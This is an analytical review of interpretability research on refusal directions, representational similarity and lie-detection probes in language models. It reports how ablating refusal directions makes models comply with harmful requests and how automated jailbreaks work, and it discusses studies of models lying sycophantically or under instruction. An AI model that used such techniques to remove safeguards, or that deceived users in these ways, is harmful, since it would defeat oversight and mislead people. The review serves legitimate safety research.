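Later layers can break this separation because they compute new values from the whole activation and write them back into it. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along v and 1 along r, and a later layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component then grows to 3. If a researcher ablates v before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the r component stays at 1.

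Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means, then ablated one of the two and tracked the other through all the layers on 128 harmful instructions. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

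They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer in question. The search penalizes such changes, so it satisfies the condition only approximately. It still found several directions nearly independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another, and each affected refusal more than a random direction did. Each new direction had a smaller effect, either because the model has few such directions or because each added condition made the search harder.

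Two further experiments support the idea that these directions play different roles in refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together reduced refusals further, and ablating four or more reduced refusals more than ablating the difference of means alone. Ablating several differences of means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. The researchers also found input text that weakened activity along one of the independent directions and often prevented refusal, so prompts can affect this direction and it is not just an artifact of editing activations.

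Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but the evidence better supports several independent inputs. In the toy model, different parts of the network could set the two coordinates without influencing each other. The directions would then be representationally independent, or very nearly so in a space with thousands of other coordinates, and ablating both would lower the sum more than ablating one, even though there would still be only one decision.

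*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason not to equate a direction that works for steering with the model's own mechanism. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the output by roughly Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ has roughly the same effect as adding v. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two coordinates, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (2, 0) or (6, −4). Similarly, activity in motor cortex along the preparation directions does not move the arm.

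Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They cover five traits, such as politeness and formality, but not refusal. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) produced similar scores. The vectors could be interchangeable, but the scores would also match if neither vector had much effect. The argument also applies only to adding vectors. Ablating v + v₀ removes a different amount from each activation than ablating v does, so a direction that passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests is harder to replace with an arbitrary one.

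*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal. It found that the directions differed geometrically, but that steering with any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

### The fewest directions that are enough

The cone search is used to find how many directions can each control refusal. This number can be larger than the number of directions needed to control refusal fully. In the toy model, the two numbers are 2 and 1, because ablating just the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) moves the harmful prompt from (3, 3) to (0, 0). Finding a five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't rule out that a single direction is enough.

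In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions control refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions beyond which more directions add little control. The definition covers both inducing and suppressing the behavior, and a response counts as a success only if it is also coherent. They compared subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions.

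For ordinary refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models. Three methods of choosing the direction worked in Qwen, and all but PCA worked in Llama. Wang and colleagues applied each method to a table of differences between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. PCA may have failed in Llama because it first subtracts the average of those differences, which is the direction that Arditi and colleagues had used. It then finds the direction in which the differences vary most from one pair of prompts to another, and that direction apparently did not control refusal.

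The result was different when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to decline every request, including harmless ones such as a comparison of nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the subspace for harmful requests did little to prevent these refusals. They also computed a new subspace from examples of refusing and complying with harmless requests. Even with five dimensions, ablating it had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many responses incoherent.

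Wang and colleagues infer that instructed refusal has a richer geometry. However, they took activations for harmful requests at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, and those for instructed refusals at the end of a complete response, when the refusal was already written. The directions they found for instructed refusal may therefore distinguish text that contains a refusal from text that doesn't, without capturing what leads the model to refuse. Five dimensions failed in this experiment, but a better choice of one or two might succeed.

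The one-direction account fits newer models less well. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* measured how often Qwen models answered harmful requests after ablation of directions found by four methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating one direction raised the rate from 1% to between 62% and 77%. In Qwen3 8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, ablating one direction raised the rate from 0% to only between 2% and 23%. Ablating five raised it to between 34% and 73%, depending on the method. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect on Qwen3 8B, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase.

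The study attributes the need for more directions to model size, because one direction was enough in Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. But Qwen2.5 7B is almost as large as Qwen3 8B, and Arditi and colleagues had found single directions in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Differences in training may matter more, or the written reasoning itself may, since a model that reasons at length has many chances to detect again that a request is harmful.

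The extra directions in Qwen3 8B also failed the addition test. Adding the first direction induced refusal. Adding the second did so for some sentences but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. Ablating the extra directions together with the first helps prevent refusal, but they aren't refusal directions in the sense Arditi and colleagues used. The causal dimension of refusal in this model therefore depends on whether one counts by ablation or by addition.

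### Refusals of harmless requests

Maskey and colleagues also examined the geometry of mistaken refusals, or over-refusals, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model might, for example, decline to translate an alarming sentence into French. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, with translation prompts close together whether or not the model had refused them. Within each group, refused prompts differed from answered ones by a small shift whose direction depended on the task.

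The single direction for harmful requests matched these shifts poorly. Ablating it lowered the refusal rate from 65% to 20% for harmful requests and from 55% to 25% for harmless tasks, so it removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. A method that adjusted the intervention to the task eliminated the mistaken refusals, and the model still refused 30% of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues describe refusal of harmful requests as causally linear, because one direction changes it, and representationally linear, because one direction summarizes most of the variation between tasks. They find neither kind of linearity for over-refusal.

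The evidence for the second kind is mixed. Over-refusals needed more principal components than harmful refusals to reach 80% of the variance. Sample size can't explain this, because there were fewer over-refusals (48 against 75) and a smaller sample tends to lower such counts. But the over-refusals came from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation. Differences between those tasks add variance unrelated to refusal, so the count may reflect the tasks more than the refusals.

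Maskey and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of up to 0.41 between the average over-refusal direction and the harmful-refusal direction, which they interpret as partial overlap. But both directions start from the same point, the average activation for harmless requests that the model answered. If three group averages are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, two directions from the same corner have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the groups have nothing special in common. The ablation results are better evidence of overlap, since removing one direction prevented many refusals of both kinds. Directions for only two tasks, from single runs on one model, are limited evidence for a general claim that over-refusal depends on the task, but a later extension to twelve tasks also found that refusal directions differed between tasks.

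### How training may concentrate refusal

Refusal often seems to depend on one main direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this partly to the first word of the refusals that models learn from, many of which begin the same way, with phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank of a matrix, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. A singular value measures how far the rows of the matrix extend along one of its main axes. In terms of the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the stable rank is

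sr = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.2, while three equal values would give a stable rank of 3.

Each row of the study's main matrix is the activation for one harmful prompt minus the average activation for harmless prompts. This keeps the shift that all the harmful prompts share, which PCA would remove. When that shift is much larger than the remaining variation, the stable rank is close to 1. On sets of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

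The explanation starts with the gradient, which tells training how to change the activation so that the model will predict the desired next token. In the last layer, the gradient for one example is

g = Wp − wᵣ

Here wᵣ is the output vector of the desired first token, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and therefore toward wᵣ. If every refusal starts with "I", every refusal example pushes the activation toward the same vector.

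The effect of variety is easy to calculate for the training targets alone. Labunets arranges them in a table with a row for each refusal, a column for each token, and a 1 marking each refusal's first token. The stable rank of this table is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common first token. If all 80 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half of them do, it is 2, and sixteen equally common openings give 16. The stable rank of the gradients may not match these values, because the model's existing predictions and its other layers can dampen or amplify the differences between targets. When Labunets paired the same 80 prompts with refusals from larger pools of openings, the stable rank of the gradients rose in both the last and middle layers.

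In the most direct test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. To make the copies comparable, each was trained until it refused at least 60% of the questions. The copies with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference of means reduced their refusals less. Since the questions were the same and only the refusals differed, this is fairly good evidence that varied openings caused both changes. However, the copies needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, which may account for some of the difference.

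The evidence that the higher stable rank made refusal harder to remove is weaker. Labunets compared released versions of OLMo-2 from successive stages of post-training and found that their stable ranks were largely the same, but ablating one direction had a much smaller effect after the first stage than after the later ones. Labunets warns against treating stable rank as a measure of causal strength.

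The experiments also covered only one model, which had a billion parameters, and tested each direction on the same prompts used to compute it. They ablated only one direction at a time. Varied training could have spread refusal over a few more directions, in which case ablating several together might still remove it.

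## Kinds of refusal and harm compared by representational similarity

A model may decline to help make a weapon, to describe a photo it can't see, or to give the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. Researchers have borrowed from representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find out whether a model represents such refusals in similar ways. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini, sets out the method for neuroscientists.

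### Comparing tables of distances

A researcher using RSA chooses a set of items, records the activity that each one evokes, and computes a distance for every pair. These distances form a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for each item. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a summary of which distinctions a representation emphasizes. The researcher then makes a second table from another system's responses to the same items and correlates the two tables, using only the entries above the diagonal because each table is symmetric. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard version for language models, in which the distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activations and the tables are compared with a Spearman correlation,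 which uses only rank order.

Take two requests about making weapons, W1 and W2, and two about baking, B1 and B2. Suppose that model A places them at (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 3), and model B, which has three numbers per activation, at (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 1). With straight-line distance, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the six pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Distance in A (rank) | Distance in B (rank) |
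|---|---|---|
| W1–W2 | 1.0 (1) | 2.0 (2) |
| B1–B2 | 3.0 (2) | 1.0 (1) |
| W1–B1 | 4.0 (3) | 6.0 (3) |
| W2–B1 | 4.1 (4) | 6.3 (5) |
| W2–B2 | 4.5 (5) | 6.4 (6) |
| W1–B2 | 5.0 (6) | 6.1 (4) |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.77. The calculation never matched a coordinate of A with a coordinate of B. Both tables are four by four because there are four requests, however many units each system has. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how the same property let Kriegeskorte and coworkers compare human brain scans with recordings of single neurons in monkeys. Both species looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects, and the researchers didn't have to decide which neuron corresponded to which part of a scan.

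The second table can also come from a hypothesis. A researcher who suspects that a model groups requests by harm would write 0 for pairs that are both harmful or both harmless, and 1 for mixed pairs. Both toy models fit that table well, but a table based on topic would be identical, so the fit doesn't show whether the models group requests by harm or by topic. To separate the two, the set needs a harmless request about weapons, such as one about the history of the longbow, and a harmful one about baking, such as one about poisoning a cake.

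Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Associations to Activations* that language model activations crowd into a narrow cone, so a high cosine similarity may only reflect a component that all items share. They therefore center the activations first, by subtracting the average. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

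Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA. It starts from two tables of activations, X and Y, with a row for each item and with each column's average subtracted. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives the linear version:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm. The formula is equivalent to computing the dot product of every pair of items in each system and taking the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when a system is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Unlike a rank correlation, it depends on the sizes of the similarities, so the directions with the most variance dominate the result.

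### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* took its 11 categories from four public collections of prompts. Some concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Others cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They tabulated the cosine similarities between the 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B.

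The directions form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for the four kinds of request that the model can't properly answer. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.13 for general safety refusals and incomplete requests. Sampling noise can't explain such differences, since fresh samples of prompts from a single category gave directions with average similarities above 0.95. The clusters also don't match the collections, since one collection supplied all four categories in the second cluster and a safety category in the first.

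This table looks like RSA, but its items are directions between averages, so it doesn't show how much individual prompts vary within a category. There is also no second table to correlate it with. A full RSA could compute the same 11-by-11 table in another model and correlate the 55 entries above the diagonal across the two tables, which would test whether the models organize refusals similarly.

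Many similarities are between 0.4 and 0.6, which are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. As with the over-refusals that Maskey and colleagues studied, two directions from a shared starting point have a similarity of 0.5 when all the averages are equally far apart. The similarities of 0.92 and 0.13 are more informative because they are far from 0.5.

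The categories might also differ in topic. The researchers labeled every prompt by subject and found that each category covered many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma along directions computed from the new prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings had little or no effect. The researchers compared these results with the unsteered model, so the test doesn't show how much steering along the original directions would have changed the wording.

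Steering along any of the 11 directions at high strength made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions had similar effects at that strength partly because refusal rates were near their maximum. At one moderate strength, refusals of harmful prompts ranged only from 91% to 99%, but refusals of harmless ones ranged from 38% for several directions to 82% for professional advice. Directions in the safety cluster approached the maximum at lower strengths. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. The researchers chose test prompts so that each unsteered model would refuse half of each kind, yet one of their tables lists refusal rates of 44% and 26% for unsteered Llama.

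The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's limits. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where refusals under the same steering most often cited safety (48%).

The researchers tested the clusters causally by ablating a direction derived from safety prompts. Gemma, which had refused all of the prompts before ablation, still refused at most 15% in each category of the safety cluster, but 34% to 45% in each of the other categories. The two clusters therefore seem to depend on partly different components, as the similarities would suggest. However, in a separate test, ablating the similarity table's direction for general safety refusals prevented less than 2% of Gemma's refusals, so directions computed from similar kinds of prompts can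 have very different effects.

The researchers looked for what the categories share using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity most distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists, and the researchers call these a shared core. Other features appeared in only a few lists and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers or short replies that the request is unclear.

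Categories can share features and still have different directions if they weight the features differently. With two features at right angles, for example, the mixtures (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. But the size of the shared core may be inflated. Most features are inactive on any given input, so fewer than 1,000 may be more active on refused prompts at the one token position studied. Features with a score of zero would then fill the rest of each list, and a tie-breaking rule could choose the same ones every time. Steering provides better evidence of a functional link to refusal, because ten features per category were enough to induce refusals and random features had a much weaker effect.

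### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm, rather than refusal, into 55 subconcepts, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained a linear probe for each on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources. Together, they averaged 65% on a mixture of new harmful prompts and school mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%.

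Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions the weight vectors of the 55 probes occupy. They define effective rank as the smallest number of singular components that account for a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. If the vectors have equal lengths, an effective rank of 1 requires an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, which would make the probes nearly identical.

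That may reflect the training data more than harm. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts from one collection and ten harmless prompts from another, so any consistent difference between the collections would appear in all 55 probes. The words that most strongly activated the probes also suggest this. The top ten words for weapons in one layer and for data theft in another have nine in common, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

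A set of harm probes can have an effective rank of 1 even when the activations contain information about harm along many directions, because effective rank describes only the probes. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were also highly accurate.

The researchers also steered Llama away from the main direction of the set. On 100 harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe responses from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. Ablating the direction raised the share only to 91%. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak, a method of writing prompts that get around refusals, from 94% to 50%.

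The steering result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding a harm direction causes refusals, which suggests that subtracting one might prevent them. The probes' main direction may not be how the model itself represents that a request is harmful. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so subtracting it could have moved activations toward harm.

### Not knowing and not being allowed

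Matched prompts avoid much of this trouble. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four requests with the same topic and format for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, all four might ask how to find a phone number. One request names someone who doesn't exist, so the model should refuse for lack of knowledge. Another names a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two are close variants that the model should answer. They kept a set only if all six of their models refused and answered as intended. Three were ordinary chat models, and the other three were versions of these trained further in both kinds of refusal.

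Son and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting its own matched controls, so the two directions don't share a baseline. At the layer where they were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across models, and was 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B. In the 11-category study, the similarity in the same model between general safety refusals and refusals of questions with no determinate answer was only 0.31. Matching the topics probably accounts for some of the difference, though the studies also used different layers and kinds of request.

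The researchers also split each direction into a common part, which lies halfway between the two directions, and a remainder specific to one kind of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. For two directions of length one, this length is always √((1 + c)/2), where c is their cosine similarity, so the split isn't additional evidence of sharing. Even two directions at right angles would have a common part of length 0.71.

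Probes transferred better in one direction than the other, a difference that cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. Probes trained on safety-based refusals correctly classified 80% to 86% of the prompts in the knowledge-based pairs, but probes trained on knowledge-based refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety-based ones. Son and colleagues infer that safety-based refusal relies more on the common component. A probe for knowledge-based refusals may also learn to recognize invented names, which wouldn't help with real people. Its threshold could also be wrong for the safety-based prompts, which would lower its accuracy.

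Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. As evidence, they found that activations for the two kinds of refusal diverge along the knowledge-specific direction mainly in the last layers. They didn't correct for the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth, so the divergence may look more abrupt than it is. In one pair of prompts, steering along the component specific to each kind of refusal also changed the stated reason for refusing, from uncertainty to safety or the reverse.

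### Representing a concept and acting on it

None of these similarities shows which parts of a model produce a refusal. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested how much representational similarity and causal effect can differ, using word tasks instead of refusals. They studied attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and add their outputs to the residual stream. The prompts gave examples of one of seven relations, such as opposites or plurals, and asked the model to continue. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

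The researchers used 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format. For every head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for each pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table containing a 1 for pairs with the same relation and a 0 for all others. A head gets a high RSA score if it groups "hot, cold" with other opposites regardless of format.

They measured each attention head's causal effect by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation was no longer recognizable, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

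The two methods selected mostly different heads, though in similar layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the 20 heads with the highest RSA scores were among the 20 with the largest causal effects. The overlap was larger in the 8B version, which has 1,024 heads. There, the top 100 heads by each measure had 28 in common, against about 10 expected by chance.

The researchers then steered the model with the summed outputs of each group of heads. The sums from causal heads worked better when the format stayed the same, but they also encoded the format. The test prompts mixed examples of English opposites with examples of English-to-French translation, and without steering the model tended to translate. For one such prompt, ending in "salty", a sum from causal heads favored English opposites when extracted from English open questions, but French opposites when extracted from French ones. The sums from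 heads with high RSA scores favored "sweet" regardless of the format they came from, but they had a smaller effect, and almost none when the prompt gave no examples of the relation.

A high RSA score therefore shows that a head's outputs are organized by a concept, but patching is needed to show that the model relies on that head. Patching can miss heads that matter, because other heads can compensate for a missing one or fail to respond to a single restored one. Opiełka and colleagues say the heads with high RSA scores may be a backup. If refusal works similarly, the heads that group harmful requests most consistently across topics and languages may not be the ones that make the model refuse. Nobody has shown this, and testing it would require repeating the experiment with requests that models refuse.

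### When models lose their refusals

Few studies have used RSA or CKA to track one model before and during safety training, and then as it loses its refusals. Existing work covers parts of this sequence.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies two Qwen2.5 models that became less safe after training on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. The 3B model fulfilled 10% of harmful requests before training and 20% after. The paper uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much training changed each layer's activations, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 23 of 36, the change was 2.27 times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. In the 7B model, this ratio peaked at 1.50 and fell below 1 in the last layers. A larger Qwen2.5 model and two models from other families didn't show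 the same pattern of losing safety while keeping their reasoning ability.

After the training, probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy, but they could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. The 3B model still left about 80% of the harmful requests unfulfilled, and the 7B model about 75%, so Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models recognize harm but no longer act on it. The training examples contained long written reasoning, so the models may instead have started deciding whether to refuse after the end of the prompt, where the probes couldn't detect the decision.

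*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used RSA and CKA to compare safety-trained models with versions made unsafe in three ways. Versions made unsafe by supervised training differed most from the originals, while those made unsafe by reinforcement learning stayed closest, especially in the early layers. Models trained by reinforcement learning on different categories of harm resembled one another more than they resembled the original. This might reflect a common unsafe state or just their shared training method.

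Representational similarity between separate models is also a poor guide to how they behave. *Skin-Deep* (2026) found that chat models from different families arranged matched prompts far more similarly than chance, but separated them most clearly at different depths. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models and found that average CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906).

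A model could stop refusing without much change in CKA. In the earlier toy model with ten coordinates, the first has a variance of 1 and alone controls refusal, while the other nine have a variance of 10 each. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and the first is set to zero for every prompt, the model never refuses, but its CKA with the original is 900/(√901 × 30), or 0.9994.

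## Truth and lying across domains

CKA compares whole sets of activations. To study a single variable, neuroscientists train a decoder to read it in some conditions, then check whether the decoder still works in new ones. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models run much the same test when they train a probe on one kind of falsehood and try it on another.

### Decoding in new conditions

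In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) studied monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden rule. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. After seeing one image under the new rule, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under it, so they had evidently inferred that the whole context had changed.

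Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex. Context, action and reward could each take two values, which gives eight conditions. An ordinary decoder for context trains on some trials from all eight conditions and is tested on other trials from the same eight. It can succeed even if the conditions lie at random places in the space of neural activity. To measure cross-condition generalization, the researchers trained a decoder on three of the four conditions in each context, tested it on the two left out, and averaged over every choice of conditions to leave out. A decoder can pass this harder test only if context changes the activity in a similar way whatever the action and reward.

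The parallelism score measures that similarity. It pairs each condition in one context with a condition in the other and takes the difference between their average activities. The score is the average cosine similarity among the four differences, for the pairing that makes it largest. It is 1 if a change of context always moves the activity in the same direction, and close to 0 if the average activities are arranged at random across many neurons.

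Both measures can also be applied to language models. Suppose a model represents true statements about geography at (0, 0), false ones at (2, 0), and true statements about ethics at (0, 3). If false ethical statements are at (2, 3), then false differs from true by (2, 0) in both domains. The parallelism score is 1, and a geography probe that flags any first coordinate above 1 also works on ethics. If false ethical statements are at (0, 5) instead, the parallelism score is 0, and the geography probe can't distinguish true from false ethical statements because both have a first coordinate of 0. A probe that adds three times the first coordinate to the second and flags totals above 4 would still classify all four groups correctly. Failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out a single probe that works in both domains.

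The two measures can also disagree. If the ethical statements were at (5, 3) and (7, 3), the differences would still be parallel, but the geography probe would flag both the true and the false ones. Its accuracy would fall to chance, but its AUROC would stay at 1 because false statements would still score higher than true ones. Bernardi and colleagues measured accuracy. Studies of lie probes usually report AUROC, which makes their test easier to pass.

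Just after the image appeared, a decoder could read the context from one of the monkeys' prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but its cross-condition generalization was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues also found that generalization was worse on trials where the monkey made a mistake, by 0.065 to 0.107 depending on the area. Ordinary decoding showed no significant drop on those trials, but the contrast is weak because the decoding estimates were much noisier and fell by 0.053 to 0.069, a similar amount in two of the three areas.

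Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, computed both scores in Llama and Qwen models on a text version of the task that replaced images with nonsense words. They compared sessions in which the model applied a new rule to words it had not yet seen under that rule with sessions in which it did not. The code for context generalized better across words in the sessions with inference (0.85 against 0.75), and its parallelism score was higher (0.50 against 0.41). Ordinary decoding was also better in those sessions. Larger models inferred the rule more often, so some of the difference may come from model size.

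Zeng and Wang then trained models only to make the difference vectors parallel, and the share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. This is better evidence that the geometry matters, although the task was unrelated to truth or lying. Because the training sorted activations by the correct context and response, it may also have taught the models something about those.

### Five types of truth and two types of lie

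For a lie probe, the domain is the condition and truth is the variable. Some earlier studies found truth probes that transferred between topics, but others found probes that failed on something as simple as negated statements and concluded that models represent several separate notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. One of the researchers, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, helped introduce representational similarity analysis.

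They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as whether *a* equals *c* when both equal *b*
- fictional, such as who carried the ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong

Another language model wrote the statements for every type except the ethical one. Ying and colleagues placed each statement in Llama's reply and averaged the activations over the reply, so Llama processed these falsehoods as its own reply but had not generated them.

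They also built two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama a multiple-choice science question, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when Llama abandoned its first answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the same expert favored the answer Llama gave first. Llama agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

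The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects a false statement, so Ying and colleagues count a true one as the lie.

Each probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the best probe for that domain.

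Researchers have concluded that truth directions lie on a spectrum. Some distinguish true from false in every domain, some in several, and some in only one, and all of them coexist in the same activations. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these directions, which may include too little of the general ones to transfer to other domains.

Ying and colleagues selected the layer and type of probe that transferred best among the five truth types, which probably favored those types. Another layer might have transferred better to the two kinds of lying. Joint training may also have succeeded simply by combining detectors for separate domains. In the toy example, the probe with weights 3 and 1 works in both domains because it adds a detector for geography to a detector for ethics, even though neither coordinate represents truth in general.

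### Are the missed cases lies?

The sycophancy result depends on the assumption that Llama still represents its first answer as true when it switches. It may instead have come to represent the new answer as true, as a student might change their mind on hearing that a professor disagrees. Llama switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been unsure. To exclude guesses, Ying and colleagues kept only questions where its first answer had a probability above 0.5, and they got similar results when they kept those where it had been correct. That makes a change of mind less likely, but Llama could still have been persuaded to abandon a correct and fairly confident answer. If it was, a truth probe that doesn't classify its reply as false is working properly.

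A probe trained on the sycophancy data separates the two cases, so the activations differ. But the probe could be detecting a conflict between the user's answer and the one Llama would otherwise have given, which exists whether Llama lies or defers.

In the expectation-inverted data, the true statements are labeled as lies. A probe that detected only false statements would therefore score close to 0, while one that detected departures from what the user expects would score close to 1. The observed score of 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Reversing its output would give about 0.72, so it had partly learned to detect literal truth.

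So the joint probe must score false statements higher in most domains and true statements higher in this one. If falsehood shifted the activations the same way under both kinds of prompt, the score along any direction would also change the same way, so the instruction to be dishonest must change how true and false statements differ inside the model. The joint probe therefore doesn't detect truth in the everyday sense, and may be closer to a detector of statements that don't fit the situation.

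The success of joint training may instead show only that activations are rich enough for a linear probe to fit many different groupings. Bernardi and colleagues found that decoders of neural activity in monkeys could separate the two groups in nearly all of the 35 ways to divide eight conditions into groups of four, including divisions that had no meaning in the task. One could check for this in language models by swapping the labels in an ordinary domain, such as ethics, and training the joint probe again. If the probe did equally well, the success of joint training would be weak evidence for a general truth direction.

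*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has a related ambiguity. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether statements were true, and telling it to answer incorrectly cut its accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%. Linear probes on its activations could still predict its answer before it replied. The researchers suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and swaps the answer in its late layers. But when a model almost always gives the wrong answer, a probe that predicts its answer also predicts the truth once the labels are swapped. The probes' accuracy under that prompt therefore can't show whether the activations represent the model's answer or the truth.

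### Weighting directions by variance

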